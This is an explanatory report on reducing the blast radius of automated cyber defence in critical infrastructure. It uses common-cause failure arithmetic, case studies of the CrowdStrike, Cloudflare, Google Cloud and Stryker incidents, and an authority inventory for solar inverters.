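# Limiting the reach of automated defence in critical infrastructure: segmentation, signed and staged updates, and canaries

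## How one automated decision can reach everything at once

Automated defence is software that watches computers and networks for signs of an attack and acts on what it finds without waiting for a person. It can cut a machine off from the network, block an address or suspend an account. Organisations adopted it because attackers automate too, and an analyst reviewing alerts one by one cannot keep up with them. Much of the detection now relies on machine learning. AI is also increasingly used to run infrastructure itself. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes AI as becoming essential to the energy grid, transport safety and communications networks, and predicts that it will leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course.

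An operator with ten thousand machines will often buy one defensive product, configure it once and run it from one console. This saves money and leaves fewer gaps for an intruder, but it also lets every machine take the same wrong action within minutes. A *universal action* is one automated action that a whole fleet takes at about the same time. The *blast radius* of a fault or compromise is the share of machines, sites or people it can affect before someone stops it. The usual way to reduce the blast radius is to divide the fleet into *segments*, each with its own control, credentials and updates, so that a failure in one does not reach the rest. Google's handbook on secure and reliable systems likens such divisions to the compartments that keep a damaged ship from sinking.

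### One infected workstation

Isolating a computer that looks infected is one of the simplest defensive actions. Microsoft has published a timeline of one case in which its security product Defender did this at the direct-selling company QNET.

A user opened a malicious file, which started an ordinary Windows utility and used it to fetch more code from an attacker's server. At 09:23:20 two detection engines raised alerts within the same second, one because of the suspicious commands and the other because the overall pattern matched real attacks. Over the next 102 seconds the software correlated the alerts, found no sign that the attacker had moved to other machines, and selected isolation as the action most likely to contain the attack. The isolation routine started at 09:25:16. Twelve seconds later the workstation could exchange traffic only with Defender's management service. The whole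 sequence took 128 seconds and required no action from QNET's security team.

Several components had to work in sequence. Sensors first recorded programs starting, settings changing and outside addresses answering. A model then turned these records into a score. Microsoft describes the model in Defender as an ensemble that includes graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models. A *policy* turned the score into a decision. Its rules set the score required for action, the action to take and which machines are exempt, and an administrator can often change them without changing any software. An orchestrator turned the decision into commands. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes orchestrators as platforms that apply predefined "playbooks" when a given event occurs, for example by quarantining a system, blocking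 traffic or revoking credentials. Finally, a small program on the workstation carried out the command it received.

The *control plane* is the set of systems that determine what other machines do. It includes the model, the policy, the orchestrator and the administrators' console, but not the workstation.

Microsoft restricts automatic containment to detectors with at least 99% precision, which means that on average no more than one containment in a hundred hits something harmless. That is a good rate for single machines, but very different patterns of error can produce the same average. A system that isolates a hundred computers a day has 99% precision if it gets one wrong every day, but also if it makes no mistakes for ninety-nine days and then gets all hundred wrong on the hundredth. The second pattern would be worse for a hospital, which could lose a hundred computers in one day.

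The isolation at QNET affected one workstation for a limited time, and staff could have released it by hand. Other actions are designed to reach further. Microsoft explains that when Defender finds the beginning of an attack on a single device, it stops the attack there and simultaneously protects every other device in the organisation by containing the compromised user across all of them. This reach is much of what the customer pays for, because an intruder blocked on one device is also blocked on the others. But if Defender wrongly identifies a user as compromised, it contains that user across every device too.

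Mistakes do more harm in *operational technology* (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, breakers and turbines. Isolating an office computer may interrupt somebody's work for an afternoon, but isolating the workstation from which an operator watches a substation leaves the substation running with nobody watching it. CISA, the American civilian cyber agency, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote guidance on AI in OT with seven partner agencies. They place predictive models mostly among the controllers and supervisory systems of individual plants, but autonomous defence of both office systems and OT appears at the enterprise level, above the plants. A decision at that level can affect many sites. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice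 them.

### Four places where one fault becomes everyone's

A mistaken isolation of one computer becomes a mistaken isolation of all of them when the mistake sits in something they share.

Machines in different cities can each judge their own data and still reach the same wrong verdict, if they run the same model and the same unfamiliar thing happens to all of them. A routine software upgrade could cause this if it makes every computer start programs overnight in an order that is new to the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured or poorly maintained orchestrator may mistake regular behaviour for an incident and isolate it. Buying from several suppliers only partly solves the problem, because apparently separate AI systems can share weaknesses, according to research covered in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

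A faulty policy can turn a model's correct scores into wrong actions, as when someone lowers the threshold for isolation from 99% to 9% or widens a rule from "workstations" to "all devices". Google gives the example of an access list, the file that determines who may use a service. Human error, or a bug in the program that generates the list, can leave it empty, and an empty list may deny access to everyone.

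Machines install the new models, policies and software versions that an update channel delivers. A file that crashes the program reading it can therefore crash that program on every machine, whether or not the detection logic is sound. Faulty files that spread this way caused the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the Cloudflare outage of November 2025.

A single administrator account can also change what automated defence does across an organisation. According to Microsoft, the roles that can configure Defender's automatic response include Global Administrator and Security Administrator. Whether the person using such an account was given it or stole it, every later step in the chain will carry out the change as designed. The attack on the medical-technology company Stryker used an account with this kind of power.

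The command system can instead be split by location. In Google's data centres, each location has its own copy of the system that certifies which jobs may run there, and machines accept jobs only from the local copy. According to the handbook, if one central system did this for the whole company, the location hosting it would be quite valuable to an attacker.

### Accident and attack

Accidents and attacks pass through the same four places but behave differently. A wrong threshold causes harm wherever it is applied, but the problem does not recur once someone has corrected it. An attacker picks the moment, looks for a way round each barrier and may attack the means of repair first. Some cases combine features of both. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes attackers who provoke an automated defence into disabling its own organisation's access, so that the damaging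 command comes from the defender's legitimate system.

The same boundaries help in all of these cases because they limit how far a command can reach, whatever caused it. If the orchestrator for the northern region holds no credentials for machines in the south, it cannot isolate them, whether the order began as a typing error, a bad score or a theft. Google therefore recommends barriers that constrain "both attackers and accidental failures". Stopping attackers requires stronger separation. If two regions have separate settings but share an administrator password, a typing error in one region's settings won't affect the other, but someone who steals the password can reach both.

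### The arithmetic of twenty regions

When several parts fail at once from a shared cause, reliability engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is what goes wrong, such as a design error, and the coupling factor is what exposes several items to it, such as shared software or maintenance staff. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, define software common-cause failures the same way. Segmentation reduces the coupling but does little to make root causes rarer, and the arithmetic below follows from that.

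(A cascade is something else. There one failed part brings down the next, as when a tripped power line overloads its neighbour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a manual from 1989, keeps cascades out of its definition.)

Suppose an operator has twenty regions, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of regional failures is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If the regions fail independently, the chance that all twenty fail in the same year is 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is effectively zero.

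Suppose all twenty are instead connected to one channel, and only that channel can fail, again with a chance of 1% a year. The expected number of regional failures is still 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 a year, but the chance of losing all twenty in the same year rises from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 1%.

An operator judging by experience would probably prefer the second arrangement, because it fails in only 1% of years, while twenty independent regions produce at least one failure in about 18% of years.

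Most real systems lie somewhere between the two. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, describes the middle ground with a single number. Let *q* be a region's total probability of failure and β the fraction of its failures that have a common cause. Then

*q* = (1 − β)*q* + β*q*

where the first term covers failures that strike one region alone and the second covers failures that strike every region together. With *q* at 1% and β at one tenth, each region has a 0.9% chance of failing alone and a 0.1% chance of failing along with all the others. The chance of losing all *n* regions is approximately

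P(all *n*) ≈ β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]ⁿ

For two regions this comes to 0.108%. For three or more it is 0.1% to three decimal places, because only the second term contains *n*, and that term is close to zero by the third region. Lowering the figure further requires sharing less or making the shared part fail less often.

| Twenty regions, each failing with probability 1% a year | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of losing all twenty |
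|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 18% | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| One tenth of failures have a common cause | 0.2 | 17% | 0.1% |
| One shared channel causes every failure | 0.2 | 1% | 1% |

The figure of a tenth is only an illustration. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist for estimating β. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, it gives 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves, so a tenth is the top of the range. But the checklist assumes that engineers have at least tried to keep redundant equipment apart. Twenty regions that load the same policy file all receive any mistake in it, so β is close to 1 for such mistakes.

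The model also tends to overestimate how often all the units fail together. It assumes that a common cause takes out every unit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 manual reports that this does not always happen in nuclear plants. The manual finds the results only slightly too pessimistic in some cases with up to three or four units, and generally too pessimistic with more. The example here has twenty. In its current handbook, the Commission notes that plant risk studies have moved to models that allow for partial failures, though it still sees a use for the beta factor where information on common causes is scarce. Such information is scarce for automated defence. For a given β, the 0.1% is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

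This ceiling is worth taking seriously because a command sent to a whole fleet fits the all-or-nothing assumption better than a batch of corroding pumps does. Attackers also choose which failures to cause, and they have every reason to target the shared channel, so an estimate of β from past accidents would probably be too low for attacks.

### When no region is left to help

On these figures, segmentation removes the worst case but does not change the average number of failures. It may raise the average slightly, because each segment needs its own copy of the configuration, and each additional copy can contain errors. An operator who cared only about the yearly count would have no reason to pay for segmentation.

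The number of failed regions is a poor measure of harm, however, because regions normally help one another recover. Suppose each of the twenty regions has one repair crew, and restoring a region takes twenty crew-days of work. If one region fails, all twenty crews go there and restore it in a day. If all twenty fail, each crew repairs its own region, which takes twenty days. Twenty times as many regions are down for twenty times as long, so the loss is 400 region-days instead of one. In general, if the crews are divided evenly among the failed regions, *k* simultaneous failures cause a loss of *k*² region-days.

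On average, the independent regions lose at most 0.24 region-days a year, even if all the failures in any one year coincide. The regions on a single shared channel lose 0.01 × 400 = 4, about seventeen times as much, although the expected number of failures is 0.2 in both cases. With β at one tenth, the average loss is 0.6 region-days a year, and roughly two thirds of that comes from the one year in a thousand when every region fails.

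Real crews cannot divide their work so neatly or arrive so quickly, which would narrow the gap, but other factors widen it. Google's handbook describes a storage system that survives the loss of single disks by copying their data onto spares. If many disks fail together, the spares run out and further failures may destroy data permanently. The handbook also counts a global network failure among the scariest kinds of outage, because it takes away the responders' ability to fix it. Automated isolation has the same weakness, because staff can release a wrongly isolated workstation at any time, but only from a computer that still works.

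## Four cases in which one change or command reached a whole fleet

Since 2024, each of the four shared points has failed at a large company: the update channel at CrowdStrike, the model's input file at Cloudflare, the policy data at Google Cloud and an administrator account at Stryker. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sell automated defence. Google's failure was in the system that decides whether its cloud accepts a request, and Stryker's attackers used the console that managed employees' laptops and phones.

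The first three cases were accidents. Each company already released some changes gradually, but it released the harmful change through a process that had no stages.

### Update: CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. An error there can crash the whole computer, whereas in an ordinary program it would crash only that program.

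CrowdStrike changes the sensor's behaviour in two ways. New versions of the software, which contain its machine-learning models, go first to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules are sent separately in small files, so the sensor can recognise a new attack technique without a software update. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company checked these files before publishing them but did not yet release them in stages.

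The fault dated from February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor added a new type of rule to catch attackers who misuse the channels through which Windows programs pass messages to one another. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the rules used in automated tests and the first ones sent to customers all had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. Engineers call this a *latent defect*, a fault that does no harm until certain conditions arise.

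At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value for the 21st input. The program that validated the file had been written on the assumption that sensors would supply 21 inputs, so it passed the file. Sensors supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when they tried to read the 21st.

CrowdStrike says it trusted the release because of a stress test in March, confidence in the validator, and the good record of four earlier rules of the same type. None of these was evidence about the 21st input, and the four earlier rules had succeeded because they never used it.

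CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed. Macs, Linux machines and Windows computers that were offline during that time were unaffected. Customers who had chosen an older version of the sensor were still exposed unless that version predated 7.11, because their choice applied to the software and not to the rules.

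Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. The sensor's driver loads early in start-up, so a machine could crash again before it could fetch a corrected file, and technicians had to repair many machines by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the update, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before it. That count includes sensors on machines that never crashed and normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so it cannot show whether the last 1% was still down.

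A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and a staged release would have limited it to a small number of machines at first. CrowdStrike has since introduced both.

CrowdStrike describes the rules as behavioural heuristics, separate from the AI on the sensor, so this was not a failure of AI. The company released its AI models in stages. An operator with strict release controls on AI models but not on ordinary settings would have been just as exposed.

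### Model: Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score each request on whether a person or a program probably sent it. Website owners write their own rules about which scores to block.

The model reads its features, the traits it considers, from a file. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network. Cloudflare (2025) defends the frequent updates by saying that attackers change their tactics quickly, and slower updates would indeed leave the model out of date.

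At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file, to improve security. The query that built the feature list selected the columns of a table without specifying the database. Until then it had returned one set of columns. The new permissions also gave it access to the underlying storage, so it returned duplicates.

Cloudflare's proxies, the programs that handle each request, reserve memory in advance and therefore accept no more than 200 features. The model normally used about 60, so the limit must have looked generous. The new file exceeded it. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, which would not by itself take 60 features past 200, and does not explain the difference.)

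The effect depended on which proxy a customer used, because Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version to a new one. The new proxy could not handle the oversized list, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page. The old proxy kept working but gave every request a score of zero, so sites that used the score to block bots began turning people away. Customers on the old proxy whose rules did not use the score saw no effect.

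The zero scores are the part of the four cases that most resembles automated defence, in which a score feeds a policy that triggers an action. Thousands of website owners can each write a different rule, but if the rules all depend on one score, a wrong score will trigger many of them at once. Having two versions of the proxy in service didn't help either, because both read the same file and the difference between them changed only the kind of damage.

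Finding the cause took most of the outage. Cloudflare was applying the permission change gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The whole network could therefore fail or recover every five minutes. This is unusual for an internal error, and the engineers thought it looked like a very large attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, also went down. In a staged release, a failure in the first stage should help engineers identify the change that caused it. Here the gradual rollout made the cause harder to find, because the change was staged within the database but the failures appeared across the rest of the network.

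An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, within minutes of the first errors. At 13:05 engineers reduced the impact by routing some services around the failing proxy. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot file was the trigger, but they did not stop new copies from going out until 14:24. A good file reached the network at 14:30, about three hours after the failures began, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

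ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on monitoring from outside the company, agrees on the start time and the kind of error. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected thousands of websites and services, including the social network X. Cloudflare published no count of sites, but called the outage its worst since 2019 and the only one since then to stop most of its core traffic.

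The outage also locked out website owners who were not already logged in to Cloudflare's dashboard, so they could not switch off any rule that was blocking their customers. The dashboard was mostly working, but its login page relied on Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile had failed.

No system checked the file's size before sending it out, and the machines that received it did not reject it safely. Cloudflare would probably have checked a customer's file this way, but it trusted this one because its own systems had generated it. It has promised to treat internal files like customer files and to add more emergency off switches, though a different change caused another outage in December 2025.

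### Policy: Google Cloud, June 2025

Google had already separated its regions in a way that should stop such a fault. Its Service Control system checks that each request a customer's program makes to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control, which reads its policies from a database in the same region.

The regions ran separate programs, but they shared data because a quota limits a customer's total use worldwide. Google copied any change in one regional database to all the others almost instantly.

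Google's incident report, which a customer copied in full into Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes two changes that were each harmless alone. On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The rollout caused no trouble in any region, but it never tested the new check, which ran only for a certain kind of policy that did not exist yet.

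The second change came on 12 June at about 10:45 Pacific time, when a policy of that kind entered the system with some fields blank. In a preliminary report the next day, Google (2025) described it as an invalid automated update. The policy reached every region within seconds. The new code had no instructions for a blank field, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Google had warned of a very similar failure in its handbook, in the example of the empty access list.

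Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The off switch they had built for the new check was ready to use after about 25 minutes, and they finished applying it everywhere within 40. But no human response could have protected any region, because the policy had reached all of them before anyone knew about it.

Restarting Service Control caused a second failure. In the large region us-central1, in Iowa, its many copies restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random, increasing interval before each retry, but Service Control did not. Engineers had to restart it slowly, and the region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's preliminary report gives the length of the whole incident as three hours, while the status tracker behind Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*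 (2025) shows that Google closed it after seven hours and 27 minutes.

Google listed more than 70 cloud products and ten office products as affected, including Gmail and Google Drive. Ventrata, the ticketing-software company that copied the report, had trouble with online checkout and payments. Customers' existing virtual machines kept running throughout, but customers could not give the cloud new instructions because the fault was in the control plane.

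Google's status page depended on the systems that had failed, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, and it failed as well.

Google names two missing barriers. One is a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects or regions at a time. With a flag, the same blank fields would have crashed only the regions where the new check was on. The other is gradual copying of the policy data. Google now says that such data must spread in steps, with time to detect problems, even when the business needs all regions to agree instantly. During a gradual rollout, a customer could briefly exceed a quota in a region that had not yet received the new limit. That seems a minor drawback for quotas, but the delay would matter more if the data were a list of stolen passwords to block.

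### Command: Stryker, March 2026

On 11 March 2026, attackers used Microsoft Intune to remotely erase devices at Stryker, which makes artificial joints, surgical tools, hospital beds and defibrillators. Stryker managed its employees' devices with Intune, which lets an administrator install software on a laptop or phone, change its settings or erase it remotely. Companies need the erase function for lost devices.

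Stryker (2026) confirmed in a letter to customers that the attackers had used Intune and that laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers no longer worked. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* relays a fuller account that an unnamed source gave to the news site BleepingComputer. According to this source, the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account, used it to create a new Global Administrator account, and ordered the wipe from the new account. Analysts cited in McCann's (2026) *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* stress that nobody broke into Intune itself; it carried out valid commands from an account authorised to give them.

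Stryker at first reported no sign of malware, and many accounts of the attack still repeat this. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected it on 23 March, reporting that investigators had found a malicious file that the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity, but that could not spread. The correction helps explain how the attackers stayed hidden, but it does not change how the order reached the devices.

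Reports differ on how many devices were wiped. A group using the name Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and taken 50 terabytes of data. BleepingComputer's source said almost 80,000 devices were wiped in a few hours. Kevin Lobo, Stryker's chief executive, mentioned 40,000 laptops and an unspecified number of phones in the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The two lower figures are compatible if the rest were phones and servers, but nobody has published a breakdown.

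The evidence supports at most "tens of thousands of devices", not the claim of 200,000, and the people who made that claim had reason to exaggerate. According to the Justice Department (2026), Iran's intelligence ministry used a Handala website to take credit for the attack as part of its psychological operations. Investigators also found no evidence that the attackers had taken any data.

Stryker took weeks to recover from wiping that lasted hours. Help Net Security's *War spreads into cyberspace after Iran-linked hackers hit medtech giant Stryker* (2026) cites local reports that thousands of workers at the company's site in Cork, Ireland, could not do their jobs. Lobo told investors that Stryker could not make products for almost three weeks, and its factories were fully operational again only in the week of 1 April. Shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some operations that needed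 patient-specific implants. Some hospitals barred Stryker's sales representatives for a time, and the company lost business from some urgent cases.

Stryker has not published a total cost. MedTech Dive reports that sales grew by 2.6% in the first quarter, compared with 10% to nearly 12% in each quarter of the previous year, and that one analyst found organic sales about $317 million below forecasts. These figures are a poor measure of the lasting loss because the company expected to recover most of the missing sales later in the year. Growth rose to 9.4% in the second quarter (Cortigiano, 2026, *Stryker's net sales climb 9.4% to $6.6B*).

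Several of Stryker's products kept working because they ran in separate environments. The care.ai hospital platform was on Google's cloud and parts of the Vocera communication system were on Amazon's, and Stryker describes both as independent of its corporate network. Its surgical software SurgiCount had a separate cloud environment with no standard route to the company's Microsoft systems. This is limited evidence that segmentation helps against a deliberate attack, because it comes from Stryker, which was trying to reassure hospitals, and does not show whether the attackers tried to reach those products.

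Vocera Ease may have come closer to being affected than the others. It ran on Amazon's cloud but used Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, to log its users in. Stryker says that this component was outside the attack, but has not said whether it belonged to the directory in which the attackers had reportedly made themselves Global Administrators. If it did, they could presumably have interfered with it.

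The missing barrier was a limit on what one account could do. In an alert a week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged organisations to restrict which devices each administrative role can act on and to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping. If, as reported, the attackers at Stryker used one account to create a more powerful one, limits on the first account would have helped only if they also prevented it from creating the second.

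### The four cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Path of spread | Missing barrier | Time to stop and repair | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update: CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A rule that used a 21st input when the sensor supplied 20 | A detection file sent to all Windows sensors online | Staged release of detection files; a check on the number of inputs | 78 minutes to withdraw the file; ten days until about 99% of sensors were online | About 8.5 million machines crashed |
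| Model: Cloudflare, November 2025 | A permission change that put duplicates in the feature file | A file sent to the whole network every five minutes | A size check; gradual distribution | About 3 hours for most traffic; under 6 for the rest | Most core traffic failed; some sites blocked real visitors |
| Policy: Google Cloud, June 2025 | A policy with blank fields | Copying between regional databases within seconds | A feature flag; gradual copying; handling of blank fields | 40 minutes to switch off the check; up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region | More than 70 cloud and ten office products disrupted |
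| Command: Stryker, March 2026 | A compromised administrator account | A wipe order sent through Intune | Limits on one account's reach; a second approval | Hours of wiping; about three weeks until factories recovered | Tens of thousands of devices wiped; production halted |

Cloudflare and Google could still send instructions to the failed machines, so their engineers undid the damage remotely within hours. CrowdStrike's customers and Stryker had to restore machines that could no longer take instructions, which took days or weeks. For an operator deciding which automated actions to restrict first, whether machines can still take instructions after a mistake may matter more than how many machines the action can reach. For example, a mistaken block on ten thousand machines may be easier to undo than a mistaken wipe of five hundred.

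### A selected sample

Four cases can show how a change spreads, but not how often this happens. Companies tend to publish long post-mortems when a failure was too visible to keep quiet. If a barrier works and a bad file crashes only ten test machines, the public will probably never hear of it. The published record therefore leaves out most of the successes, as well as failures at companies that prefer not to discuss them.

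The accounts also come largely from the companies concerned, which know most about the faults but want to keep their customers. None of the four cases involves a power grid, or a model that produced the same wrong result from sound data everywhere it ran. Concern about that last kind of failure is based on how such models work, not on these incidents.

The causes that CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists for a run of outages in November 2026 have little in common, though such prominent failures are easily mistaken for a trend. Microsoft's email service failed around the world for about a day. A router replacement at the Federal Aviation Administration then led to what CityNews calls the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years, and three days later a hardware fault slowed payments at JPMorgan Chase. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), the founder of one security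 company called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent very unlikely but would not rule it out.

Rob Karas, an official at CISA, and his team compared that week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks. He told a conference on 18 November that outages were "up a little bit" but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026). This is good evidence against a sudden, widespread surge in outages.

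Karas's comparison is weaker evidence about blast radius. He compared a single week with a single year, which is too short to show a long-term trend, and his figures cover the number of outages, not their size. Since a shared channel makes failures rarer but larger, the share of very large outages could have grown while the count held steady, or it could equally have stayed the same. To find out, someone would have to record for several years how many people or machines each outage affected.

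## Measuring how much one authority can command

Before an outage happens, an operator can estimate how large it could become by listing who and what can give orders to its machines and how far each order would reach. The list should include every detection model, policy store, update server, signing key, administrator role and outside vendor. A signing key is a secret number that a vendor uses to prove an update is genuine. For each entry, the operator records which actions it can order, how fast, how many machines or how much physical capacity they could affect, and whether staff could undo them.

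Solar power makes a good example because researchers have already done much of the counting. Solar panels produce direct current, which a device called an inverter converts into the alternating current that the grid uses. Most inverters connect to the internet, so that owners can follow their output and manufacturers can fix faults remotely. Here is part of the inventory for an invented manufacturer whose inverters handle 12 gigawatts (GW):

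| Authority | What it can order | Reach | Time to reach everything | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the manufacturer's cloud | Start, stop or change output | 12 GW | Seconds | Remotely |
| Policy store | Change the voltage and frequency at which inverters disconnect | 12 GW | Minutes | Remotely, if staff kept the old settings |
| Update server with signing key | Replace the inverters' software | 12 GW | Hours | Possibly a visit to each site |
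| Attack-detection model | Cut suspicious inverters off from the cloud | 12 GW | Seconds | Possibly a visit to each site |
| Aggregator, which sells the power of many small plants together | Raise or lower output | 0.8 GW | Seconds | Remotely |
| Installer | Change settings at its own sites | 0.02 GW | Minutes | Remotely |

The update server and the signing key share a line because an attacker would need both if the inverters check signatures. If the inverters don't check them, the server alone has a reach of 12 GW.

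Capacity is a better measure of how much one authority can command than the number of machines, since one inverter in a solar park can handle as much power as hundreds of household inverters. A hospital group might count beds instead, and a telephone company might count customers.

The entries should record what each authority can technically do, whatever its contract permits. The consultancy DNV took this approach in *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study for the solar trade association SolarPower Europe. DNV assumed that anyone with remote access to an inverter could start and stop it, change its settings and replace its software. Many brands restricted such access, but no regulation required them to, and DNV's engineers had often found no restrictions when they inspected plants.

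An inverter with faulty software, like the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, may be unable to accept the command that would repair it. DNV reports that when the US standards institute NIST tested five inverters, only one could restore its settings from a backup. A technician would have to set up the others by hand, and for many rooftop systems nobody has written the settings down.

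### Finding what regions share

Suppose a utility divides control of its 3,000 substations equally between a north and a south region, each with its own orchestrator, administrators and update server. If the administrators of both regions log in through the same identity provider (the service that checks passwords and grants access), whoever controls that service can log in as any of them and command all 3,000 substations. The inventory therefore needs a separate line for the identity provider, with a reach of 3,000. Without it, the largest reach listed would be 1,500.

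In general, the reach of an authority *a* is

reach(*a*) = Σ *c*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is the capacity of machine *i*, and the sum covers every machine that *a* can command directly or through something else it controls.

An engineer can find the indirect routes by starting from an ordinary machine and working upwards. The first step is to identify what can send the machine commands. The next is to establish who can log in to the system that sends them, who can create those accounts or reset their passwords, and what has to be running for the login to work. At Stryker, an engineer using this method would have traced control from the device console to any account that could create a Global Administrator. At Google Cloud, the same method would have led from the regional databases to the process that copied data between them.

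The machines' own records are a check on the engineer's diagram. If machines in two regions trust the same certificate or contact the same outside address, the regions share a dependency, even if the diagram shows them as separate. Invoices can also show that products with different names come from one supplier or run in one cloud account.

Some shared items have no owner who would think to list them. DNV found that default usernames and passwords are very common in solar plants of every size. A default password works at every plant that never changed it, so it reaches as far as an administrator account, but nobody owns it. A list of manufacturers would also omit Solarman, an independent cloud service that manages solar equipment and has access to roughly 200 GW. The security company Bitdefender found flaws in Solarman that would have let an attacker take over any account.

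### Setting a ceiling

Whether 12 GW is too much depends on how much the sector can lose at once and still run. For a hospital group, that limit might be the number of emergency patients that neighbouring hospitals can take, and for a water company, the number of pumps that can stop before the reservoirs run low. Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second, so grid operators keep a reserve for sudden losses and publish the rule that sets its size.

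Alternating current on the European grid runs at 50 cycles a second. When a large power station fails, this frequency falls, and reserve plants automatically raise their output to stop the fall. Under Article 153 of EU Regulation 2017/1485, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set the reserve for continental Europe equal to a "reference incident" of 3 gigawatts (GW). According to ILR (2025), Luxembourg's regulator, this is the worst combination of outages that the operators expected. Conventional power stations generally don't exceed 1.5 GW, so the reserve would cover the loss of about two of the largest at once.

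DNV took its threshold from this reserve, but in December 2025 the grid operators' *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* replaced the old sizing rule with a probabilistic method. Under ENTSO-E's *Methodology for performing the probabilistic dimensioning of FCR in CE synchronous area*, the reserve should be large enough to fall short no more than once in 20 years. The 3 GW figure appears to remain as a minimum. When the French utility EDF asked for the rule to state that the reserve is the larger of 3 GW and the calculated amount, ENTSO-E (2023) acknowledged the point. That figure is still a sensible starting point for a ceiling, though the reserve may now be larger.

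The grid should therefore survive a sudden loss of 3 GW. In 2023 two French nuclear plants tripped at the same moment, cutting supply by 2.66 GW. The frequency dropped only to about 49.88 hertz, well above the level at which the grid starts disconnecting customers automatically. DNV estimates that a loss of 10 GW would most likely set off a cascade of outages, but says a more precise figure needs further research and probably varies by area.

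DNV warns that a targeted compromise of 3 GW could have significant implications for the grid, partly because an attacker can do more than switch inverters off. An attacker could also make many inverters push the local voltage up or down together, and the rapid swings might cause safety equipment to disconnect other generators nearby. DNV simulated some of these scenarios but kept the details out of the public version for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check how severe the effects were. A ceiling in gigawatts is also a rough measure, because 3 GW in one region could do more harm than 3 GW spread across the continent.

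### How DNV assessed the risk

DNV scored each attack scenario from 1 to 5 on its impact on the grid, how easy it would be to carry out and how likely it was, then multiplied the three scores. A product of 25 or more counted as high risk and 40 or more as critical. A sudden loss of more than 10 GW scored 5 for impact, while a slower loss of the same size scored 4 because it gives the grid time to adjust.

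| Scenario | Impact | Ease | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder uses the access of an installer or other third party | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| An intruder uses a manufacturer's access | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| A manufacturer cooperates in the attack | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 |

All three count as high risk. Multiplying such scores is crude, because an attack that scores 4 for ease is not twice as easy as one that scores 2. DNV therefore treats every scenario in the same band as equivalent. Taken literally, the multiplied scores would rank the theft of an installer's password above a manufacturer deliberately shutting down more than 10 GW. The deliberate shutdown scored lowest for likelihood because it has no precedent and might count as a declaration of war.

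That ranking may be reasonable for deciding which weakness to fix first. But impact matters more when setting a ceiling, because likelihood estimates for events that have never happened are little better than guesses.

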